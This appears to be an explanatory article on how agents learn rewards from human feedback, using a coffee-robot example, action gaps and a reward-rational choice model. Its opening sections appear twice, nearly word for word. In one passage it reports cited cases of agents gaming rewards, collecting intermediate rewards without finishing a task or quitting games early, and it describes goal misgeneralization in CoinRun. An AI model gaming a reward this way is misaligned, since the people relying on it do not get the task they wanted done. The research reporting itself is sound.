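# What an agent learns from marked moments, corrections, comparisons and demonstrations

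## In what ways can a person tell an agent what they wanted?

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people teach a system by reacting to its behaviour or showing it better behaviour, instead of writing down its objective in advance. Researchers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. A person can point out a moment that mattered, say what should have happened instead, pick the better of two attempts, or demonstrate the task. Each method gives different but incomplete information about what the person wanted.

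### Agents, rewards and the need for feedback

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. Researchers use a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score, to represent what a person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

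This works well when somebody can write the reward function, as in a game with a score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the function should be for a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. Nobody has a short answer, and a rough one can reward the wrong behaviour. The survey cites agents that collected intermediate rewards without finishing the task, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. They add that a true reward function may not exist where the judgement is one of taste.

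The designer therefore uses a program to estimate a reward function from people's reactions to behaviour. The agent trains against this estimate, usually in repeated rounds, so the accuracy of its goal depends on how well the program infers reward from those reactions.

### One robot, one cup of coffee

Suppose a household robot carries coffee from the kitchen to its owner's desk, in a trip with four moments. At moment 1 it leaves the kitchen. At moment 2 it crosses a rug and passes a sleeping child in the same few steps. At moment 3 it passes a vase, and at moment 4 it sets down the cup. The owner's only complaint, which the robot has not been told, is that it went too close to the child.

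The owner could give a **neutral mark** by tapping moment 2 on a recording of the run to mean "this mattered". From this the robot can learn which moment to look at, but not whether the owner approved, whether it was the rug or the child that mattered, or what it should have done.

A **signed mark** also shows whether a moment was good or bad. From a thumbs-down on moment 2, the robot can tell that its owner disapproved, but the rug and the child are still equally good explanations, and it doesn't know which route to take instead. In *Grana* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, twelve annotators gave this kind of feedback on 100 trajectories by marking the stretches of video in which the robot performed poorly or lost progress. Marking took 1.4 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for assigning numerical scores, and reviewers accepted 90 per cent of the marks without revision,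 compared with 76 per cent of the scores. Unmarked stretches counted as normal performance. That is reasonable for a paid annotator who watches every second, but the coffee robot's owner may have left the vase unmarked either because the robot passed it well or because a phone call distracted them.

With a **correction**, the owner states or shows what should have happened, for example "at moment 2, take the hallway instead." This tells the robot what to do differently but not why, because the hallway avoids both the rug and the child. If the owner had said "stay on the rug, but keep to the far edge, away from the child", the robot could have ruled out the rug as the problem. How much a correction reveals therefore depends on which alternative the person picks, and a person who mainly wants coffee may pick the most convenient one.

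For a **comparison**, the robot makes a second run, this time through the hallway, and the owner chooses the better of the two. The owner is judging each run as a whole, so if the hallway run was also slower and spilled less, the preference could rest on any of these differences. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, comparisons determine only the relative order of two clips, not the reward of individual steps.

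## In what ways can a person tell an agent what they wanted?

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people teach a system by reacting to its behaviour or showing it better behaviour, instead of writing down its objective in advance. Researchers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. A person watching the system can mark a moment that mattered, say what should have happened instead, pick the better of two attempts, or demonstrate the task. Each method gives the system different, incomplete information about what the person wanted.

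### Agents, rewards and the need for feedback

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, from start to finish. Researchers represent what a person wants with a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

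This works well when someone can write the reward function, as in a game with a score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the function should be for a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. Nobody has a short answer, and a rough function can reward the wrong behaviour. The survey cites agents that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. They add that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste.

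So the designer works backwards from people's reactions to behaviour. A program fits an estimated reward function to those reactions, and the agent trains to maximise the estimated reward, usually in repeated rounds. Errors in inferring reward from reactions become errors in the agent's goal.

### One robot, one cup of coffee

Suppose a household robot carries coffee from the kitchen to its owner's desk, and we divide the trip into four moments. At moment 1 it leaves the kitchen. At moment 2 it crosses a rug while passing a sleeping child. At moment 3 it passes a vase, and at moment 4 it sets down the cup. The owner's only complaint, which the robot does not know, is that the robot went too close to the child.

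The owner could give a neutral mark by tapping moment 2 on a recording of the run, meaning "this mattered". The robot learns where to look, but not whether the owner approved, whether the mark was about the rug or the child, or what it should have done.

A signed mark also indicates whether the moment was good or bad. After a thumbs-down on moment 2, the robot can rule out approval, but either the rug or the child could be the reason, and the robot still has no alternative route. In *Grana* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, annotators gave this kind of feedback by marking the stretches of a video in which the robot performed poorly or lost progress. Twelve annotators worked through 100 trajectories. Marking took them 1.4 minutes per minute of video, against 2.6 for assigning numerical scores, and reviewers accepted 90 per cent of the marked videos without revision, against 76 per cent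 of the scored ones. Unmarked stretches counted as normal performance, which is reasonable when the annotator's job is to watch the whole video. But the coffee robot's owner may have left the vase unmarked because the robot passed it well, or because a phone call distracted them.

With a correction, the owner states or shows what should have happened, for example by saying "at moment 2, take the hallway instead." The robot now knows what to do differently, but not why, because the hallway avoids both the rug and the child. If the owner had said "stay on the rug, but keep to the far edge, away from the child", the robot could have ruled out the rug as the problem. How much the robot learns from a correction therefore depends on which alternative the person picks, and a person who mainly wants coffee may pick the most convenient one.

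For a comparison, the robot makes another run, this time through the hallway, and the owner chooses which of the two was better overall. If the hallway run was also slower and spilled less, the owner's preference could rest on any of these differences. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain only the relative order of two clips and do not determine the reward of each step. To address this, it has people label their choices with reasons.

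Finally, the owner can get up and carry the cup along the preferred route, which is a demonstration. The robot sees one complete acceptable run. Unlike a correction, a demonstration does not start from a trajectory the agent produced, a distinction made in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). The owner's walk does not single out moment 2, so the robot has to work out which difference matters when the owner also walked faster and stopped to close a window. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

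An owner who is close enough may also grab the robot during a run. The timing of this intervention works as a mark, and what the owner does next works as a correction. Unlike a correction made after the run, an intervention prevents anyone from seeing how the run would have ended.

Some of these ambiguities have a simple algebraic form. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops alike, as evidence that the person prefers one trajectory to another. They take reward to be a weighted sum of features. If the person always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward, each piece of feedback yields an inequality,

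w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(other)) ≥ 0,

where w lists the weights and Φ adds up the features along a trajectory, counting later steps for less. Leave that discount aside and let the features be "crosses the rug", "passes the child" and "passes the vase". The hallway correction removes one rug and one child and changes nothing else, so the robot learns that w(rug) + w(child) ≤ 0. A robot that hates rugs and is indifferent to children satisfies this perfectly well. The far-edge correction removes only the child, and yields w(child) ≤ 0. A neutral mark yields no inequality of this kind, because the owner has not preferred anything to anything. How probable each explanation becomes after each signal is a further question, which needs a model of how people choose their feedback.

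### What happened and what should have happened

A mark on moment 2 is factual feedback because it is about something that happened. "Take the hallway instead" is counterfactual feedback because it is about something that should have happened but didn't. A comparison between two recorded runs is factual, since both took place. A demonstration is counterfactual if the owner gives it in response to a run that went wrong, but not if the owner gives it before the robot has ever moved, because there is no earlier run for it to correct.

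Metz and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2024 framework, which they built from a survey of 141 papers. One of its nine dimensions is whether feedback has an observed or a hypothetical target. In their example of a robot with a wet mop, "You made the carpet wet when placing the mop over it" has an observed target, while "You should walk around it to avoid dripping water" refers to a hypothetical or even counterfactual scenario. The same distinction applies to language models, where a person can rate the answer a model gave or write a different one.

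The observed/hypothetical distinction sorts feedback by its *target*, the behaviour it responds to, while the factual/counterfactual distinction sorts it by its *content*, the behaviour it describes. Corrections are therefore both observed and counterfactual. Metz and colleagues list them as observed because a correction responds to behaviour that the person saw. But a correction such as "you should walk around it" describes a run that did not happen, and their own account of corrective feedback says that the person must imagine a hypothetical sequence of actions.

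The distinction between observed and hypothetical behaviour matters for learning, and Metz and colleagues give a formal reason. Observed behaviour comes from the agent's own policy, while hypothetical behaviour may lie far from anything the agent would do. By that test a correction counts as hypothetical, since the robot may never have entered the hallway. An earlier version of the scheme, in *RLHF-Blender*, was closer to the factual–counterfactual distinction. There, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) contrasted observed behaviour with behaviour that the person *generates*, and warned that generated behaviour needs separate treatment because it does not come from the agent's policy. Kaufmann and colleagues add an intermediate category, "co-generative", for feedback in which the person both watches and produces behaviour.

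### Why a bare mark needs company

Kaufmann and colleagues also sort feedback by whether it can train a reward model on its own. The classes that can, which they call primary, include critique, comparisons and improvements (which cover corrections and interventions). Supplementary classes can only be used alongside a primary one. An example is importance feedback, in which a person indicates what was relevant to the objective.

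Their reason is that importance "needs a base task with respect to which the importance is defined". If the robot on the coffee run learns only that moment 2 mattered, a policy of hugging the child and a policy of avoiding the child fit equally well. Something else must indicate the direction. A thumbs-down does so, which is why a signed mark, one that indicates good or bad, belongs with critique among the primary classes, while a neutral mark does not.

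The survey applies the idea of importance to parts of what the agent sees as well as to moments. It describes a 2021 study by Guan and colleagues in which people compared pairs of behaviours and also outlined the regions of the image that mattered. The learning program then altered the other regions at random, on the assumption that the person's preference would stay the same, and so got many training examples from one answer. It is less settled what "important" should mean for a moment in time.

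"Supplementary" input can still be useful. *Masked IRL* (2025) pairs demonstrations with spoken or written instructions and uses a language model to identify which parts of the situation are irrelevant. Training then pushes the learned reward to stay constant when only those parts change. If the coffee robot's owner carried the cup down the hallway and said "don't wake the baby", this method could rule out the rug and the vase as irrelevant, which the demonstration alone could not do.

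| Signal | By content | Target, in Metz and colleagues | Class, in Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mark | factual | observed | supplementary |
| Signed mark | factual | observed | primary |
| Comparison of two runs | factual | observed | primary |
| Correction | counterfactual | observed | primary |
| Demonstration | counterfactual, if it answers a run | hypothetical | a starting point for later feedback |

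### The coin on the right

The confusion of rug and child has a well-known counterpart in a video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same behaviour in every training level. Features that always occur together in the training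 cases are confounded, so an agent cannot tell from those cases which one the person cares about. Misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training cases but is not the intended one.

An agent shows goal misgeneralization only if it stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Falling into a pit on an unfamiliar level is a more ordinary failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully, even though its observations included the negative rewards it was collecting and it would have done better by standing still.

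The coin in CoinRun had always been next to a wall, so "go to the wall" was another stand-in that fitted the training levels, along with "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different wrong goal from the same levels, and gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

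When training data leave two features confounded, they do not determine which one an agent will follow, and there is little reason to expect it to follow the intended one by default. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran over 100 training sequences with coloured shapes as goals and tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage with a different goal.

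A few cases that separate the features can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which such cases are too rare. It assumes that total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and that training gets the agent to within ε of the best possible average. If the separating situations make up a share of ε or less, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as well trained, though training won't necessarily produce one.

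Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found the same problem when the reward was learned from comparisons instead of built in. In one of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and end there, still water and success occur together, so a reward function fitted to people's preferences may reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

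The coffee robot cannot tell whether its owner wants it to avoid the rug or the child until some route involves one without the other. More feedback in the same house may not be enough. Larian and colleagues show that some ambiguity about the reward remains even after unlimited feedback in a single environment, and that changing the environment can remove it. A robot that has learned only to keep off rugs will appear to behave correctly until the child falls asleep on the bare floor, where it has not learned to avoid the child.

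## What does it mean to say that a moment mattered?

When the coffee robot's owner taps a moment on the recording, the robot learns which moment the owner picked, but not why they picked it. "This mattered" can have at least four meanings:

- The reward was at its highest or lowest there, as when the robot spills the coffee.
- The choice of action made the biggest difference there.
- Repairing that step would have changed the outcome, and repairing any earlier step would not.
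- That was the first step that was wrong in itself, whether or not it did any harm.

The annotators' instructions in *Grana* came close to the first meaning, low reward, but an owner with a tap button has no instructions.

To measure how much a choice of action matters, researchers use a quantity called Q. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows a particular policy from then on. The action gap is the difference between the best and the worst action:

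I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over the actions a available in s.

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) defines the importance of a situation as the gap in expected reward between the best and worst available actions. If every action leads to the same expected reward, the gap is zero and it makes no difference which one the agent takes. Torrey and Taylor have in mind games where any move will do at some moments, but at others a single move can decide whether the player wins or loses. A trained agent can calculate the gap from its Q-values, but a person has to estimate it by watching.

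### A wrong key and a locked door

Suppose an agent has to open a front door, and the keys to the front door and the shed hang on labelled hooks. At step 1 the agent turns the wrong way, which wastes a little time but loses no points. At step 3 it takes the shed key. It walks to the front door, tries the lock at step 9 and sets off an alarm, losing 4 points. It then rattles the handle, losing no more points, until a person stops it at step 12. Opening the door would have earned 10 points, and the agent would have lost 1 point by going back to swap keys.

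The agent receives its lowest reward at step 9, but the first step that is wrong in itself is step 1, where it sets off in the wrong direction. Correcting only that step doesn't change the outcome, because the agent still takes the shed key. The earliest correction that does is at step 3, where taking the right key lets the agent open the door.

The action gap depends on who acts afterward. Suppose an expert takes over right after the action. At step 3, the right key leads to 10 points and the wrong key leads to 9, because the expert swaps it at once, so the gap is 1. At step 9, turning back leads to 9 points and trying the lock leads to 5, because the alarm goes off before the expert can do anything, so the gap is 4.

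Now suppose the original agent carries on, and always tries the lock with whatever key it holds. At step 3, the right key leads to 10 points and the wrong key to −4, a gap of 14. At step 9 there is no gap, because an agent that turns back for one step will return and try the same key.

| Meaning of "this mattered" | Step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 9 | The alarm costs 4 points |
| Largest action gap, if an expert carries on | 9 | The expert can undo the wrong key cheaply, but not the alarm |
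| Largest action gap, if the agent carries on | 3 | The agent never swaps keys |
| Earliest repair that changes the outcome | 3 | With the right key, the agent opens the door |
| First step wrong in itself | 1 | The agent turned the wrong way |

No row of the table contains step 12, although that is when the person acted.

Who acts next also matters in practice. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out that a teacher's Q-values are accurate only if the student then follows the teacher's policy. A student usually returns to its own policy after receiving advice, and that policy is least like the teacher's early in training, when the student needs advice most. In their example, a person plays Pac-Man for short-term survival, and a far-sighted teacher may suggest a move that helps only if the player follows it with several others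 that the player does not intend to make.

Whether a step is wrong in itself depends on what the agent could have known. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding the step at fault in a failed run, tells its judge to assess each action against the information available at the time. If the hooks had been unlabelled, taking the shed key would have been a reasonable guess, even though correcting it would still have saved the run. As *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) observes, a sound decision can also fail because the environment is unpredictable, so a bad outcome does not show that any step was wrong.

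### What the agent learns from a mark on step 9

Suppose the person gives step 9 a thumbs-down, meaning only that things went badly there. An agent that assumes the mark identifies the cause will look for what was new at step 9, which was the door, and may learn to avoid doors. That policy fits the mark because it never sets off the alarm, but the agent will also never open the door, even when it has the right key.

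Silence about the other steps makes this worse. The agent carried the shed key from step 3 to step 8, and nobody complained. If it treats unmarked steps as acceptable, it will take those steps as evidence that the key was fine.

A thumbs-down on step 3 can also mislead. An agent that reads it as a report of low reward may learn to avoid the hooks. But if the agent knows that the mark is about its choice of action, and there are only two keys to choose from, the mark gives the agent the same information as a correction.

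In mathematical reasoning, what a label means affects what a system learns from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares ways to label the steps of a solution for training a model that scores each step. Researchers can label a step as good if a language model can still reach the right answer from it, or they can ask people whether the step is correct. The scoring model trained on the first kind of label did best at choosing among eight finished solutions and worst at finding wrong steps. The one trained on human judgements did worst at choosing solutions and best at finding wrong steps, with the least training data.

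Here too, the label depends on the model that continues from the step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that a wrong step can pass a test of whether the model can still reach the right answer, because the model catches the error later, and that a correct step can fail because the model is too weak to finish the solution. Such tests also take a lot of computation. Labelling nearly a million steps, with eight attempted completions for each, took about 23,040 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

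### The decisive step in a failed run

Developers of software agents face a similar problem when a long run fails and they need to find the step to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts labelled the agent and the step at fault in each run.

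Their formal definition rests on repair. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(t) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

The definition depends heavily on how the steps after the repair are handled. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps as they were and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes step 1 the decisive error in the key-and-door run, because correcting the wrong turn and then everything after it opens the door. *ReCast* (2026) uses the same term but has the unchanged system run again from the repaired step. By that test, the decisive error is step 3, not step 1.

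Running the system again with one step changed can make that step look less important than it was, because the system may later undo the change. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures the importance of a sentence in a language model's written reasoning by replacing it, letting the model continue many times, and checking how much the distribution of final answers changes. Models often bring the removed idea back a few sentences later, so the sentence looks less important than the idea was. Step 3 would look unimportant in the same way if the agent put the right key back and fetched the shed key. The study therefore adds a second measure, which estimates the effect of keeping the idea out of the whole text. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which uses the simpler measure, finds that sentences that make plans or deal with uncertainty matter more than sentences that calculate or recall facts.

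The step where a failure becomes visible is often not the step that caused it. In one run that *DeFA* (2026) analyses, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Both the human label and the automatic method place the error at step 16. A method that uses fewer resources, in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), scores every step and takes the lowest-scoring one as its estimate of the decisive error. In the key-and-door run, this would work if the score fell as soon as the agent took the shed key, but it would pick step 9 if the score fell only when the alarm went off.

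Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give some idea of how often these meanings pick out different steps. For 88 of the runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled, they looked for the origin of the failure, which they define as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end. The origin matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the usual reason was that a plan or fact sheet already contained a wrong assumption, which the decisive step acted on. When it came later, the labelled step was mostly a real error that the agents then fixed, and a different fault made the run fail. The median origin was 18 per cent of the way into the run, and the failure appeared a further 67 per cent of the run later. A language model did this annotation and nobody has yet checked it against human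 annotators, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution.

People can agree reasonably well on which step was decisive when they share a definition. For failed runs of coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Its annotators also repaired the labelled step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue. The results supported the claim that the labelled step contributed to the failure, but could not show that it was the only cause.

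### Is a mark really about what happened?

Marks count as factual feedback, but there is an argument that this is true only on the surface:

1. To know that a step had a large action gap, or that repairing it would have changed the outcome, a person has to make a judgement about actions the agent did not take.
2. A person who marks a step because it mattered has made a judgement of this kind.
3. The mark transmits only the position of the step.

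If all three premises hold, the person has reasoned about what should have happened and passed on only where that reasoning pointed.

The first premise follows from the definitions. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) states it explicitly and assumes access to an oracle that gives the ideal action at every step. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had no oracle and had to reason for themselves. If a browsing agent didn't find a fact, they visited the websites to check whether it was there. They spent 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

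The second premise is weaker, because people can notice trouble without knowing a remedy. A passenger who hears the brakes grind can mark that moment with no idea what the driver should have done. The passenger is reporting a bad experience, so the mark is factual. Even trained annotators may sometimes mark on this basis. Under the guideline that Zhang and colleagues used, annotators were allowed "some subjectivity" and had to pick one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

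Software agents can also fail to fix an error after it has been noticed, though this isn't direct evidence about people. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem. No response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

In a middle case, the person believes that some of the actions not taken are much better than others but does not know which. A spectator at a penalty kick, for example, knows that the goalkeeper's dive matters a great deal, but not which way the goalkeeper should go. So the argument holds for marks based on the action gap, but the person may have no useful correction to withhold. A person who judges that a repair would have changed the outcome usually does have a correction, since it is hard to judge a repair without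 having one in mind. Marking a step as wrong in itself may require only knowing a rule that the step broke.

### Advice on a budget

If some moments matter more than others, a teacher with limited time should save its teaching for those moments. Torrey and Taylor tested this by having one program, which had already mastered a game, teach another that was learning it from scratch. In Pac-Man, the student trained for 1,000 games, but the teacher could give advice only 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the teacher could give advice 100 times.

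"Teaching on a Budget" compared four ways for a teacher to use a limited budget of advice. In early advising, the teacher gave advice in the first situations the student met until the budget ran out. In importance advising, it gave advice only when the action gap, the difference in value between the best and worst actions, exceeded a threshold. In mistake correcting, the student announced its next action, and the teacher gave advice only if the gap was large and the action was wrong. Predictive advising worked the same way, except that the teacher had to guess the student's next action.

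How much advice helped depended on the student. Some Pac-Man students used 16 simple features, with which an agent can reach about 2,600 points a game. For these students, every strategy beat no advice, importance advising beat early advising, and the two strategies aimed at mistakes did better still. Other students used 7 carefully engineered features, with which an agent can reach about 3,800 points. Early advising didn't help them significantly, but importance advising did, and mistake correcting again did better.

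Advising at important moments helped less reliably than advising at important moments when the student was likely to make a mistake. When a 16-feature teacher advised a 7-feature student, both strategies aimed at mistakes helped, but neither early nor importance advising was significantly better than no advice. Predictive advising depended on guessing the student's actions well, and when the teacher's accuracy fell to 61 per cent, it did slightly worse than importance advising. The differences between strategies were smaller in Mountain Car, where moments differ less in importance. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which makes every strategy except early advising look better than it would with a threshold fixed in advance.

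In all of these experiments, the teacher told the student which action to take, and the student took it. No teacher told a student only that a moment mattered, so the results show where a correction helps most, but not how much a mark helps without one. They do suggest that a mark on an important moment is wasted if the student would have acted correctly anyway.

Counting messages also understates a human teacher's effort, because the teacher has to watch the whole run to find the moments worth commenting on. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* counts the teacher's attention as well, and reduces the attention needed by letting teacher and student decide together when to give advice. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the expert. Three agents learned a grid game together, asking for advice in situations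 that were unfamiliar to them and giving it in situations that were more familiar. An adviser in such a team has to calculate the action gap from Q-values it is still learning, so it can be wrong about which moments matter.

### Marking key steps directly

A few systems let people mark moments without giving any other feedback. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, including keypoints, which are the important time steps an annotator marks in a recorded run. In their example, the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its target, and the annotator marks those two moments.

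Yuan and colleagues then use the marks to train a predictor that takes the agent's current situation and outputs the nearest marked one. The agent's policy receives this prediction as an extra input and treats it as a subgoal. They tested the method in two simulated mazes where the agent learned from recordings and the reward was sparse. With keypoints, the average normalized score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in the medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the large one. They ran each version only three times, and the scores varied widely between runs. They compared keypoints only with no subgoals, so some of the gain might have come from having any reasonable intermediate goals, whoever picked them.

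The annotators' marks did not show whether a moment was good or bad, so the designers decided that the agent should try to reach marked moments. This suits moments such as picking up the right key. With a mark on step 9 of the failed run, however, this rule would send the agent to the front door with the shed key in its hand. An agent that took the same mark as a report of low reward would keep away from the door.

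## How much does each kind of feedback reveal about the goal?

Two agents can receive the same mark on step 9 and respond in opposite ways because their designers made different assumptions about why people mark steps. Estimating how much a signal reveals therefore requires a model of how people choose their feedback. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a model that covers signals as different as demonstrating a task and switching a robot off. The model treats each piece of feedback as a choice among the feedback a person could have given, and assumes that people tend to choose what leads to higher reward. For example, an owner who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the owner preferred it to stop.

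### From a choice to a belief

The designer starts by listing the options the person had, called the choice set. For a comparison, these are the two runs on the screen. A person giving a demonstration sees no such list, so the designer assumes the person chose among all the trajectories they could have produced.

The designer also needs a grounding, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a button press. Pressing the off switch is grounded as what the robot did up to that moment, followed by standing still. Leaving the switch alone is grounded as what the robot was about to do.

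Then comes the rule for how people choose. If r is the reward function and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c translates into, the probability that a person picks c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β stands for how rational the person is. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. In between, they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that a person falls short of the best option by some average amount. Among all the choice rules with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumption about the person.

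Finally, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

The agent multiplies its earlier belief in each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have given this feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If it has several pieces of feedback, it multiplies by the probability of each one, assuming they are independent given the reward function.

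| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs shown | The run chosen |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory demonstrated |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's run, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Improvement | The robot's run and the person's better version of it | The run chosen |
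| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | The run up to that moment and then standing still, or the whole run |
| Credit assignment | Every stretch of a fixed length within one run | The stretch chosen |

Jeon and colleagues use credit assignment as an example of feedback that someone might invent. A person looks at one run and picks the stretch with the highest reward. This is a signed mark, and picking the worst stretch would be the same kind of feedback with the sign reversed. The choice set contains only parts of that run, so the person has to pick a best stretch even if the whole run was dreadful. The mark therefore ranks parts of the run against one another, but doesn't compare them with what the robot could have done instead.

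Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Their model therefore treats a thumbs-down on a whole run as a choice of the run the person expected, which may exist only in their head, over the run the robot produced.

Spoken feedback needs a grounding too, so Jeon and colleagues translate an instruction into all the trajectories that comply with it, each equally likely. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said something else. The robot can infer this only if it considers what else the person might have said.

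### The coffee run in numbers

Suppose the coffee robot considers three explanations equally likely: its owner minds it crossing the rug, passing the child or passing the vase. Whichever action the owner minds lowers the reward by 2, nothing else affects the reward, and β is 1. The original route crosses the rug and passes the child at moment 2, then passes the vase at moment 3.

The owner marks moment 2 as the worst of the four. If the rug or the child matters, moment 2 is worth −2 and the other moments are worth 0, so the probability of this mark is e² / (e² + 3) = 0.71. If the vase matters, the owner would mark moment 2 only by mistake, with probability 1 / (e² + 3) = 0.10. The robot therefore lowers its probability that the vase matters from 33 to 6 per cent, and raises the probabilities for the rug and the child to 47 per cent each. It could not learn which of those two matters from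 any number of further marks on moment 2.

Now suppose the owner sends the robot on a new route that avoids the rug but still passes the child. If the only alternative was the original route, an owner who minds the rug picks the new one with probability 0.88. An owner who minds the child finds both routes equally bad and picks the new one with probability 0.50. The correction therefore favours "rug" over "child" by 1.76 to 1.

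The owner could also have demonstrated this route, choosing it from four that cover every combination of crossing or avoiding the rug and passing or keeping away from the child. An owner who cares about the rug would demonstrate it with probability 0.44, and one who cares about the child with probability 0.06, so the demonstration favours "rug" by 7.39 to 1. A comparison gives the same ratio if the owner prefers this route to one that crosses the rug but keeps away from the child.

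| Feedback | Probability if the rug matters | If the child matters | If the vase matters | Rug against child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on moment 2 as the worst | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1 to 1 |
| Correction: around the rug, past the child | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.76 to 1 |
| The same route, demonstrated from among four | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 7.39 to 1 |
| The same route, preferred to one over the rug and away from the child | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 7.39 to 1 |
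| Correction: avoids both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

All the routes in the table pass the vase. A correction that avoids both the rug and the child, like the hallway route, makes the vase a less likely explanation but leaves the rug and the child equally likely.

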